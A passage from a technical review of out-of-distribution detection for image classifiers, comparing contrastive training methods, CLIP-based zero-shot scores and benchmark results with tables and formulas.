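| Shuffling parts of the image | 73.1% | 90.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 85.5% | 89.3% |
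| Blur | 88.0% | 89.2% |
| Masking out a patch | 84.3% | 88.5% |

Treating rotated copies of an image as negatives makes the network sensitive to orientation, which is a useful clue to whether a picture looks normal, while treating them as positives trains it to disregard that clue. The auxiliary classifier also contributes to the 94.3%, since contrasting the rotations without it gave 91.6%.

These gains came with no improvement in classification. A linear classifier was right on 90.5% of images when trained on SimCLR's features and 90.2% when trained on CSI's, both learned from CIFAR-10 without labels. Features that separate the classes well are evidently not always the best for detecting unfamiliar images.

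### When rotation changes nothing

Some kinds of image have no normal orientation. Tack and colleagues trained CSI on photographs of textures and tested it on images of textiles. A rotated texture looks like another ordinary texture, so treating it as a negative pushes apart images that belong together. Detection was worse than with plain SimCLR when CSI used rotation to create negatives, but better when it used Gaussian noise. Tack and colleagues point out that steel surfaces and aerial photographs also have no normal orientation.

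The CSI paper suggests testing an alteration before using it. An engineer first trains plain SimCLR and checks how well its score separates altered images from originals. When SimCLR was trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, the AUROC was 85% for rotation, 84% for shuffling and 69% for an edge filter. The two alterations that SimCLR detected best also improved CSI the most. The test requires no OOD examples, but the engineer must still come up with candidate alterations, and the one SimCLR detects best may not be the best for detecting new kinds of object.

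In Tack and colleagues' experiments, using real OOD images as negatives made detection worse. They attribute this to the loss, which also forces the network to distinguish the OOD images from one another, something detection doesn't require.

CSI also requires a lot of computation. Sun and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet comparison because training would have taken three months on eight graphics processors.

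### Adding class labels

One way to use labels in contrastive training is to add the SimCLR loss to the usual classification loss, as Winkens and colleagues (2020) did, using the Mahalanobis distance as the score. They also proposed a measure of how hard an OOD test is, based on the average probability with which an ensemble of classifiers mistakes the OOD images for a given ID class. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses the same measure.

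Adding two losses means choosing how much weight each should get. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, avoided this by putting the labels into the contrastive loss itself. The basic SSD uses no labels. It trains with SimCLR, groups the training features into clusters, and scores an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest cluster. The labelled version, SSD+, replaces SimCLR's loss with the supervised contrastive loss (SupCon) of Khosla and colleagues. For a copy i, let P(i) be all the other copies in the batch with the same label, and let |P(i)| be their number. The loss is then

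L_i = −log [ (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{k∈P(i)} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

SimCLR treats images of two different dogs as negatives and pushes their features apart. Supervised contrastive training treats them as positives, so the features of all dogs form one compact cluster, away from the cats. Sun and colleagues compared ordinary and supervised contrastive training with both kinds of distance. The table gives average FPR95.

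| Training | Distance | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 37.9% | 87.4% |
| Ordinary | Nearest neighbours | 29.2% | 54.7% |
| Supervised contrastive | Mahalanobis (SSD+) | 16.5% | 63.2% |
| Supervised contrastive | Nearest neighbours | 11.1% | 38.5% |

Both changes helped, and on CIFAR-10 changing the training helped more than changing the distance. Part of the gain from contrastive training may come from its length, since the contrastive networks for CIFAR-10 trained for 500 passes through the data and the ordinary ones for 100. Near-OOD images remained difficult to detect. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the contrastive network with nearest neighbours accepted 39% of CIFAR-100 images, compared with 46% for SSD+.

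Contrastive training can improve the MSP baseline. Tack and colleagues made a labelled version of CSI in which two images are positives only if they share class and rotation. They trained a linear classifier on the resulting features and used its MSP as the score. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 85.8% for ordinary training to 88.6% with SupCon and 90.5% with CSI. Averaging CSI's predictions over the four rotations gave 92.2%. With the same averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.1%, compared with 93.0% for the ordinary classifier.

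### Making room between the classes

Clusters need to be far apart as well as compact. *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ming, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a fox, which a network trained on cats and dogs may place between the two. If the directions of the cat and dog clusters are 60° apart, a fox halfway between them is only 30° from each. Widening the angle to 120° puts the fox 60° from each cluster, which makes it easier to detect.

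Their method, CIDER, represents each class c by a prototype μ_c, a vector of length one that follows the average direction of the class during training. For a normalised vector z_i with label c(i), the first loss makes the clusters compact:

L_comp = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ exp(z_i·μ_c(i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·μ_j/τ) ]

This is the usual classification loss with the prototypes as the weights. The second loss spreads the C prototypes out:

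L_disp = (1/C) Σ_i log [ (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} exp(μ_i·μ_j/τ) ]

CIDER trains with two losses. The dispersion loss, L_disp, is large when class prototypes point in similar directions, and the compactness loss, L_comp, is large when images' embeddings lie far from their class prototypes. CIDER minimises L_disp + 2L_comp, then uses the nearest-neighbour score to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) images. After SupCon training on CIFAR-10, the embeddings of in-distribution and OOD images were on average only 30° apart. CIDER increased this separation by about 42%.

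The table gives results for ResNet-34 networks trained on CIFAR-100. The averages cover five OOD datasets, one of which is the scene collection Places365.

| Method | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC | FPR95 on Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 83.1% | 75.3% | 84.4% |
| Energy | 70.7% | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| CSI | 67.5% | 84.8% | 79.1% |
| SSD+ | 67.2% | 85.9% | 77.7% |
| SupCon, nearest neighbours | 60.2% | 86.1% | 80.7% |
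| Winkens and colleagues' method | 59.6% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| CIDER | 46.9% | 87.7% | 79.6% |

CIDER had by far the lowest average FPR95, but its lead in AUROC was under two points. Much of the improvement came from LSUN, where its FPR95 was 16%, against 49% for SupCon with nearest neighbours. On Places365, every method in the table accepted more than three quarters of the OOD images, and CIDER's AUROC was lower than that of the energy score (73% against 76%). Spreading the classes out helps if unfamiliar inputs land between them, but a wider gap between dogs and cats doesn't help detect a fox that the network places among the dogs.

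### Which part of the method helps

Müller and Hein's 2025 experiments help separate the effect of the features from that of the score. Their 44 networks include a ResNet-50 trained with SupCon and one trained without it. The table gives average FPR95 over five OOD datasets, with ImageNet as the ID data.

| Score | Ordinary ResNet-50 | SupCon ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| Energy | 95.9% | 47.3% |
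| Energy with ReAct | 99.4% | 42.1% |
| ASH | 80.3% | 40.6% |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 52.0% | 44.5% |

The SupCon network gave better results with every score except the unnormalised Mahalanobis distance, which failed almost completely. That distance depends on the norms of the features, which SupCon's loss leaves free to vary because it depends only on angles. Once Müller and Hein normalised the features, the distance worked about as well as the other scores. ASH and ReAct, which use logits computed from altered features, did slightly better, so contrastive features are also useful for detectors that don't rely on distances.

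The comparison involves only two networks, which may differ in other details of training. These may matter a great deal, since ReAct did far better on the ResNet-50 and test sets that its inventors used. Distance-based methods do have an advantage on some newer networks, such as the Swin-B transformer that Hassan and colleagues tested.

Other recent work trains the norm directly. Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that OOD images often resemble the backgrounds of ID images, such as the branches behind a bird. A convolutional network computes a feature vector for each region of an image. Ye and colleagues treat a region as background if the classifier, given only that region's features, assigns the correct class a very low probability (below 1% for ImageNet and CIFAR-100). They then fine-tune the network with the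 usual classification loss plus a penalty on every background vector z whose norm exceeds a limit μ:

penalty = max(‖z‖ − μ, 0)

On a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, this also reduced both the norms for real OOD images and the overconfident predictions on them. Like CSI, the method creates substitutes for OOD data from the training images. CSI relies on rotated photographs being useful substitutes, while this method relies on OOD images resembling the backgrounds of training images. That is plausible for scenery and textures, but less so for a new kind of animal that fills the picture.

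## Detection with large pretrained encoders, from 2021

A network trained only on cats and dogs may classify a fox as a dog, because nothing in its training requires features that distinguish foxes from dogs. Researchers designed contrastive methods such as CSI to learn more from the ID images. From 2021, researchers increasingly started from an encoder, a network that turns inputs into feature vectors, already trained on a far larger and more varied collection. If that collection contains foxes, wolves and dogs under separate labels, the encoder must learn features that distinguish them. A detector for cats and dogs can then use those features, even though its own training set contains no foxes.

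Engineers usually adapt such an encoder by fine-tuning it, or training it further on the ID classes. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suggest that broad pretraining also makes a classifier less likely to rely on shortcuts, which are features that happen to separate the training classes but have little to do with the objects. An extreme example would be a classifier that looks only at the first pixel of each image.

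### Fine-tuned transformers

Fort and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, a near-OOD test on which the best earlier AUROC was about 85%. Most of their networks were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes. They fine-tuned each network on CIFAR-100 and scored images by MSP or Mahalanobis distance.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
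|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (BiT), smaller | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Convolutional (BiT), larger | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| Vision Transformer (ViT) | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT with convolutional first stage | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT pretrained without labels (DINO) | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

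The larger convolutional network classified slightly better than the plain ViT but was clearly worse at detection, so accuracy does not explain the difference. Attention does not explain it either, because MLP-Mixer has none and did almost as well as the ViT. Koner, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues (2021) got nearly the same result in *OODformer* with their own fine-tuned ViT. Their AUROC was 96.1%, and 98.6% when they swapped the two datasets.

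The last two rows help separate the effect of labels from that of pretraining in general. DINO, the forerunner of the DINOv2 encoders, learns from images alone. After fine-tuning, it matched the accuracy of the ViT stopped early, but its AUROC was four points lower with the Mahalanobis distance and more than seven points lower with MSP. Labels for thousands of other classes evidently help, but DINO with the Mahalanobis distance still beat the earlier record without them.

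To see how hard the task was, Fort and colleagues sorted the tiny images themselves and estimated their own AUROC at 96%. They had to remember only the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which made the task easier for them than for the networks.

They also used a few OOD examples to train a small classifier on the encoder's features. The classifier had extra outputs for the OOD classes, and the score was the total probability of the ID classes. One image per OOD class, ten in all, raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. This method would suit an engineer who already has some examples of the unwanted inputs, but it does not help with kinds nobody anticipated.

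### Matching images with captions

OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, raises the cosine similarity of the N real pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong pairings (*Machine Learning for Brain Disorders*, 2023). This is contrastive learning that pairs each image with its caption instead of pairing two altered copies of the image.

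Once the model is trained, a user can build a classifier by writing down class names. The text encoder turns "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" into vectors, and an image gets the label whose vector is most similar to its own, even if none of the labels fits. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses no training images of the classes.

Fort and colleagues found that adding the names of the OOD classes greatly improves CLIP's detection. With only the CIFAR-100 names, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69.5%. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names and using the total probability of the CIFAR-100 names as the score raised the AUROC to 94.7%. For images of house numbers, adding the single word "number" raised it from 93.1% to 99.7%. CLIP's features could already separate these images, but the method relied on names for the OOD classes, which engineers rarely know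 in advance.

### Maximum concept matching

Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, proposed a score that uses only the ID class names. Let s_i(x) be the cosine similarity between image x and the text for class i. The maximum concept matching (MCM) score is

s(x) = max over i of exp(s_i(x)/τ) / (exp(s₁(x)/τ) + … + exp(s_K(x)/τ))

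MCM is MSP with similarities as the logits, usually at a temperature of τ = 1. The softmax helped, although it often makes detection worse in ordinary classifiers. With ImageNet as the ID data, MCM had an average FPR95 of 43%, compared with 69% for the largest similarity without a softmax.

The reason lies in the small range of the similarities. A matching text typically has a similarity of about 0.3 and an unrelated one about 0.1, as Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*. On that scale, τ = 1 is already a high temperature. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, show that the score is then approximately

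s(x) ≈ 1/K + (max s_i − mean s_i) / (Kτ)

MCM therefore ranks images by how much their best match exceeds their average match, as ODIN does at a high temperature without its perturbation. An OOD image tends to match all the class names about equally badly.

With a larger CLIP model, MCM reached an average AUROC of 91.5% on ImageNet, compared with 89.0% for a large ViT fine-tuned as Fort and colleagues had done. Training on ID images still improved detection. When Ming and colleagues used ImageNet's labels to train a new last layer on CLIP's image features, the energy score reached an AUROC of 93.5%, and FPR95 fell from 38% to 29%.

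### Negative labels

Jiang and colleagues designed NegLabel to provide the benefit of OOD names without knowing the OOD classes. It takes tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database, and keeps the 10,000 least like the ID class names. It scores each word by the 5th percentile of its distances from all the class names, because using the minimum would let one odd class name exclude a useful word.

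If t_j(x) is the image's similarity to negative label j, the score is the share of the softmax that goes to the ID names:

s(x) = Σ_i exp(s_i(x)/τ) / (Σ_i exp(s_i(x)/τ) + Σ_j exp(t_j(x)/τ))

Jiang and colleagues set τ = 0.01 and split the negative labels into 100 groups, then average the groups' scores so that one accidental match has less effect. The score sums over all the ID names, so an image that fits two of them equally well does not score lower for it.

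Suppose the classes are cat, dog and horse, and the negative labels are "aircraft" and "sausage". The similarities below are invented.

| Image | Cat | Dog | Horse | Aircraft | Sausage | MCM, τ = 1 | NegLabel, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.350 | above 0.999 |
| Aeroplane | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.334 | below 0.001 |
| Hot dog | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.354 | 0.047 |

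Both scores rank the aeroplane below the dog. MCM puts the hot dog above the dog, because "dog" stands out even more clearly from the other two names. NegLabel gives the hot dog a low score because "sausage" fits it better than "dog" does. Without "sausage" on the list, the hot dog would score almost 1.

A long list makes such a match more likely. Jiang and colleagues also give a statistical argument for length. Suppose each of M negative labels independently matches an ID image with probability 1% and an OOD image with probability 1.2%. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 1.2, with a standard deviation of about 1, so the count barely distinguishes ID from OOD images. With 10,000 labels, the expected numbers are 100 and 120, with a standard deviation of 10 or 11. Real labels are not independent, though, and a longer list eventually includes words that fit the ID images.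 The table gives the average FPR95 on ImageNet.

| Negative labels | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 43.9% |
| 10,000 chosen at random | 34.7% |
| 1,000 least similar | 36.1% |
| 10,000 least similar | 25.4% |
| 50,000 least similar | 31.7% |

Even random words helped, although part of that gain may come from the different formula. The improvement was largest on iNaturalist's images of plants and animals, where FPR95 fell from 32% to 2%. On textures it fell only from 59% to 44%.

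Choosing words unlike the class names may leave out the ones most useful for near-OOD images, such as "fox" for a cat-dog classifier. EOE, another method from 2024, instead prompts a language model for categories that look like each ID class. According to *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026), AdaNeg adapts its negative examples during use, drawing on images that are probably OOD. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) criticises the usual selection rules for missing semantic relations between words.

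### When the encoder has seen the unfamiliar classes

CLIP was probably trained on many pictures of aeroplanes, house numbers and hot dogs. In *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this OOD information leakage and warn that it could inflate a detector's results, because the detector may recognise the test classes from pretraining instead of inferring that they are unfamiliar. The objection also applies to Fort and colleagues' transformers, which were pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a dataset that includes animals and vehicles of the kinds in CIFAR-10.

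Ming and colleagues define an input as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes in the user's task, regardless of what was in the encoder's pretraining data. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) adopt the same definition in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*. They argue that the older definitions no longer fit because CLIP's training covers so much.

For many purposes, it does no harm if the encoder has already learned to recognise the outliers. A food app should reject a selfie, even if its encoder has learned to recognise faces. But a high AUROC then shows that the system can recognise familiar things outside the list of in-distribution classes. It is weaker evidence that the system can detect objects that have never been photographed before or that are not named in any caption.

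The bacterial DNA test offers some evidence on that harder case. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters of DNA sequences, then fine-tuned it on the ten ID classes. The pretraining data included some other bacteria but none of the 60 classes in the final test. Using the Mahalanobis distance, the transformer reached an AUROC of 77%, compared with 65% for an earlier convolutional network. Exposure to the test classes during pretraining cannot explain this gain, but pretraining may not account for all of it because the new network also had a different architecture.

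The choice of pretraining data affects detection. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compared CLIP models trained on two collections, WIT and LAION. At equal accuracy on the ID classes, the WIT models detected OOD images better in three settings. Overlap between the outliers and the pretraining data can also interfere with outlier exposure. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), researchers fine-tuned CLIP with 15 million of its own pretraining images as the outliers. They think this damaged its features by pushing away images that CLIP had already learned to represent well.

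Li and colleagues recommend testing on specialised images, such as tissue slides and satellite pictures, which overlap less with web photographs.

### Results that depend on the task

De la Jara and colleagues ran a much broader test, with 17 ID datasets, three image-text models and seven detectors. When the ID data were satellite pictures or line drawings, MCM performed close to chance. These images match none of their class names clearly, so the best match does not stand out even when it is correct.

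Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one ID dataset. The table shows some of the CLIP results. The ImageNet figures are worse than those of Ming and Jiang partly because the OOD images differ.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest similarity | 72.7% | 14.5% | 61.5% | 23.5% |
| MCM | 60.0% | 19.4% | 82.4% | 30.8% |
| NegLabel | 46.2% | 36.1% | 88.7% | 69.0% |
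| Mahalanobis | 96.6% | 18.1% | 37.7% | 0.2% |

NegLabel was the best of the four on ImageNet and the worst on the three smaller datasets. When the task changed, about nine in ten of its negative words stayed the same as for ImageNet. De la Jara and colleagues conclude that WordNet covers the differences between ImageNet and its OOD sets well but other differences poorly.

They explain the contrast between the first two rows by distinguishing level from sharpness. Level is how well the image matches its best class name, and sharpness is how far that match exceeds the average. MCM, like any softmax score, discards level. On CUB-200, a set of bird species, level separates the datasets almost perfectly. Using the largest similarity as the score gave an FPR95 of 2%, against 23% for MCM. On ImageNet, sharpness is more useful.

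The method converts the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among unlabelled ID images and uses the lowest of the three as the new score, so an image scores high only if all three are high. An image at the 80th percentile for MCM and sharpness but the 3rd for level scores 3%. Over five main tasks, this lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. Replacing level and sharpness with random noise raised the rate to 54.1%, so the gain did not come just from adding conditions. The method can fail when one of the signals is noisy and overrides a good detector's score, and it made results worse in a few of 65 combinations of detector and dataset.

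Zero-shot detectors also still perform worse than fine-tuned encoders on the test that Fort and colleagues used, in which CIFAR-100 is the ID data and CIFAR-10 is the OOD data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an AUROC of 84.2% with a newer way of choosing negative words. The fine-tuned transformers had reached 96% five years earlier, with the help of labelled ID images.

Training only a new last layer on fixed features can make better use of those images than fine-tuning. *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) compared the two with a large CLIP model on ImageNet-based tests and found that training only the last layer gave an average AUROC 7.3 points higher. The best detection score also varies with the encoder. For fine-tuned ViTs, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation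 and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) found that the leading scores mostly measure how much of an input's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training features.

### Text classifiers and language models

Pretraining also helps detect OOD text. Fort and colleagues cite 2020 work by Hendrycks and others in which pretrained transformers did this better than earlier networks. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a study that tested LLaMA models of several sizes and found that fine-tuning on ID text can improve detection further.

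The same survey describes a detector that compares a language model before and after fine-tuning. Written so that higher means ID, its likelihood ratio is

s(x) = log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_pretrained(x)

The pretrained model serves as the background model, as in the likelihood ratios for images. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a model on customers' questions. "What time is it?" is a common sentence, so both the pretrained and fine-tuned models give it a high likelihood, and its score is low. A question about overdraft fees is rarer in general text, but fine-tuning greatly raises its likelihood, so its score is high. The ratio removes much of the advantage that short or common sentences have under plain likelihood.

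Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, use a language model to write artificial OOD texts, which removes the need to collect real ones. They tested the method on nine pairs of ID and OOD datasets, for tasks such as recognising toxic comments, judging sentiment and detecting harmful output from other language models. False positive rates fell sharply, in some cases to zero, while accuracy on the ID task stayed high. The method depends on the artificial texts resembling real OOD texts. A language model may write more realistic examples when it has been trained on text like the test sets than when the OOD inputs are of an unfamiliar kind.

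## Comparisons of the families on shared benchmarks, from 2022

The inventors of detectors mostly chose their own test images, and some, like ODIN's, tuned their methods on samples of those images. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) ran an early comparison that used different OOD images for tuning and testing. They tuned each detector's threshold and other settings on ID images and one set of OOD images, then measured its accuracy on a different OOD set. For example, they could tune a detector to separate handwritten digits from clothing, then test whether it also rejected printed letters. ID and OOD images counted equally, so guessing would score 50%.

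To show why the extra dataset matters, Shafaei and colleagues trained a network directly to separate two datasets. It did so almost perfectly, but its accuracy averaged only 68% on a third dataset.

The evaluation ran each method on 308 combinations of datasets. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy was still below 80%. MC dropout and deep ensembles did worse than a linear classifier applied to the logits. Pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training image beat both MSP and deep ensembles on average. The likelihood of PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, was worse than guessing in some settings. These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC because they also fall when the threshold is badly placed, but an engineer also has to choose a threshold without seeing future OOD inputs.

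### OpenOOD and its rankings

Most researchers continued to test on small images. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, surveyed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them. They also noted that classes in different datasets can overlap in meaning. For example, a classifier trained on the scenes of Places365 sensibly labels an ImageNet photograph of an alp "mountain", but a test that treats all of ImageNet as OOD counts this as a missed detection.

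OpenOOD gave researchers common datasets and code in 2022. A serious flaw in its first version was that the extra OOD images for training shared classes with the test images, so a method like outlier exposure could learn to recognise classes it was supposed to find unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues corrected this in version 1.5 by using different OOD classes for training, tuning and testing. They also removed about 2,500 test images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes, left out the faulty resized images released with ODIN, and trained each CIFAR network three times.

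The tuning is still not completely independent of the test data, because for CIFAR the OOD tuning images come from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and the near-OOD test includes other classes from the same dataset. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tuned on random noise instead. Their detector, the Vendi Novelty Score (VNS), measures how much an image would add to the diversity of the training features, weighting the classes by their predicted probabilities.

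The table combines results from Zhang and colleagues with those from Pasarkar and Dieng, because Pasarkar and Dieng used OpenOOD's CIFAR networks and the two sets of results match for MSP and nearest neighbours. It gives AUROC averaged over the near-OOD or far-OOD datasets, using ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

| Family | Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
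|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Classifier outputs | ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 74.8% | 89.5% |
| Classifier outputs | Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Altered features | ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| Altered features | ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| Ordinary features | Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
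| Ordinary features | Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8% | 92.2% | 77.0% | 86.4% |
| Ordinary features | Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| Features and outputs | VNS | 91.2% | 94.1% | – | – |
| Contrastive training | CSI | 89.5% | 92.0% | – | – |
| Contrastive training | CIDER | 90.7% | 94.7% | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Training on OOD images | Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% | – | – |

Zhang and colleagues' main results leave out MC dropout, deep ensembles and density models of pixels, so this benchmark does not show how the Bayesian and generative families compare with the others.

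ODIN had beaten MSP by wide margins in its original tests, but it did worse than MSP on CIFAR-10, even for far-OOD images. On ImageNet, it scored four points higher than MSP on far-OOD images and one point lower on near-OOD images. ASH was the best detector in the table on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues concluded that no method is best on every benchmark.

Contrastive training did not have a clear advantage either. On near-OOD images, CIDER matched nearest neighbours on an ordinary network when the ID dataset was CIFAR-10, but scored seven points below MSP when it was CIFAR-100 (73% against 80%) or ImageNet. Simpler changes to training did better on CIFAR-10. A network that also learned to recognise rotations, without contrastive learning, reached 92.7% on near-OOD images. LogitNorm, which holds the length of the logit vector constant during training, reached 92.3%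 on near-OOD images and 96.7% on far-OOD images. CSI also lowered the classifier's accuracy, from 95% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 77% to 62% on CIFAR-100.

Outlier exposure was best on near-OOD images by a wide margin, and reached 88% on CIFAR-100. But its training outliers and the Tiny ImageNet pictures in the near-OOD test are both small versions of ImageNet photographs, though from different classes. On far-OOD images with CIFAR-100, where the outliers resembled the test images less, outlier exposure scored 81%, slightly below nearest neighbours on an ordinary network.

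Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors in a setting where corrupted and restyled images of known classes count as ID. This setting was difficult for every detector, which suggests that many of them react to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

On ImageNet, Pasarkar and Dieng averaged their results over a ResNet-50 and two transformers. VNS had an FPR95 of 39%, compared with 45% for the relative Mahalanobis distance with normalised features, 60% for MSP and 76% for ASH. SCALE and its successor AdaSCALE beat VNS on the ResNet-50 but not on the transformers. Near-OOD images remained hard to detect, and even VNS accepted 76% of those in SSB-hard as in-distribution. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 classes outside ImageNet's usual 1,000.

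### When two measures disagree

Ye and colleagues report more favourable results for contrastive training. Their table shows averages over six OOD datasets for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 40.95% | 92.09% |
| ODIN | 33.06% | 89.64% |
| SSD+ | 19.93% | 96.82% |

All six OOD datasets show house numbers, textures or scenes, which would count as far-OOD in OpenOOD, so SSD+'s large lead may not extend to near-OOD images. One of the six is the faulty resized LSUN set.

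ODIN improves on MSP by one measure and falls behind it by the other. This can happen because FPR95 depends on a single threshold and AUROC on all of them. AUROC is the share of ID images that score higher than an OOD image, averaged over the OOD images. For any OOD image that the detector rejects at the FPR95 threshold, this share is between 95% and 100%. If F is the FPR95, r is the average share for rejected OOD images and a is the average share for accepted ones, then

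AUROC = (1 − F)r + Fa

On textures, ODIN lowered FPR95 from MSP's 50.0% to 45.7%, but AUROC fell from 89.7% to 83.2%. These figures imply that a random ID image outscored a random accepted texture between 79% and 84% of the time with MSP, and between 63% and 69% of the time with ODIN. ODIN therefore accepted fewer textures, but gave those it accepted much higher scores relative to the ID images. If an engineer could tolerate rejecting more than 5% of ID images, a stricter threshold would probably catch many of the textures that MSP missed, but fewer of those that ODIN missed.

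The averages also combine datasets with very different results. ODIN improved both measures on the three sets of LSUN and iSUN scenes but worsened both on images of house numbers, where FPR95 rose from 34% to 44%.

### Cleaning the test sets

An OOD test set can contain objects from the training classes. If half of its images show ID classes, a perfect detector would accept 95% of those, so its FPR95 would be 47.5% even though it made no mistake on the real OOD images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, found such contamination in the popular OOD test sets for ImageNet. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, reports that more than half of the images in some of these sets showed objects from ID classes.

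Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned samples of the old sets and built a new one, NINCO. According to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), it has 5,879 images from 64 classes, each inspected by hand. *ImageNet-OOD* followed later in 2023 with about 31,800 images from 637 classes, also chosen by hand to isolate semantic shift. Once the contamination was removed, many detectors worked better than their earlier scores suggested. But many combinations of detector and classifier failed simple tests with artificial images, so a detector that works with one classifier may be unsafe with another.

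By 2026, strong networks did well on the cleaned sets. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested EVA02-L, a large transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, with 21 post-hoc detectors. The best detector for each set had an FPR95 of 12% on the cleaned older images, 17% on NINCO and 19% on ImageNet-OOD. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the best detectors were chosen after the test.

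Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a harder set from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Some of ImageNet's ID test images belong to none of its thousand classes, such as a picture of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, labelled "electric ray". The team examined 2,597 images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any class. Two annotators judged each image using a language model's description, a reverse image search and pictures of similar ImageNet classes, and a third joined them when they disagreed. The annotators judged 655 images OOD and 962 ID, but could not decide on the other 980, more than a third of the total.

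On the 655 OOD images, the best detector for EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 65%. Seven other networks did about as well or worse, with the best at 64% and a ResNet-50 at 80%. With so few images, each figure has a margin of error of up to four percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap from NINCO. The sample is extreme, since ImageNet's annotators had already mistaken every image in it for a known class. Images that people confuse in this way would be less common in an ordinary stream of OOD images.

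Image-text models did no better with the ID class names alone. NegLabel with words from WordNet had an average FPR95 of 75% over eight models. Rozumnyi and colleagues replaced those words with terms closely related to each class, which the WordNet list seldom included. A language model generated the terms, and the average fell to 59%.

### A trained class among the unknowns

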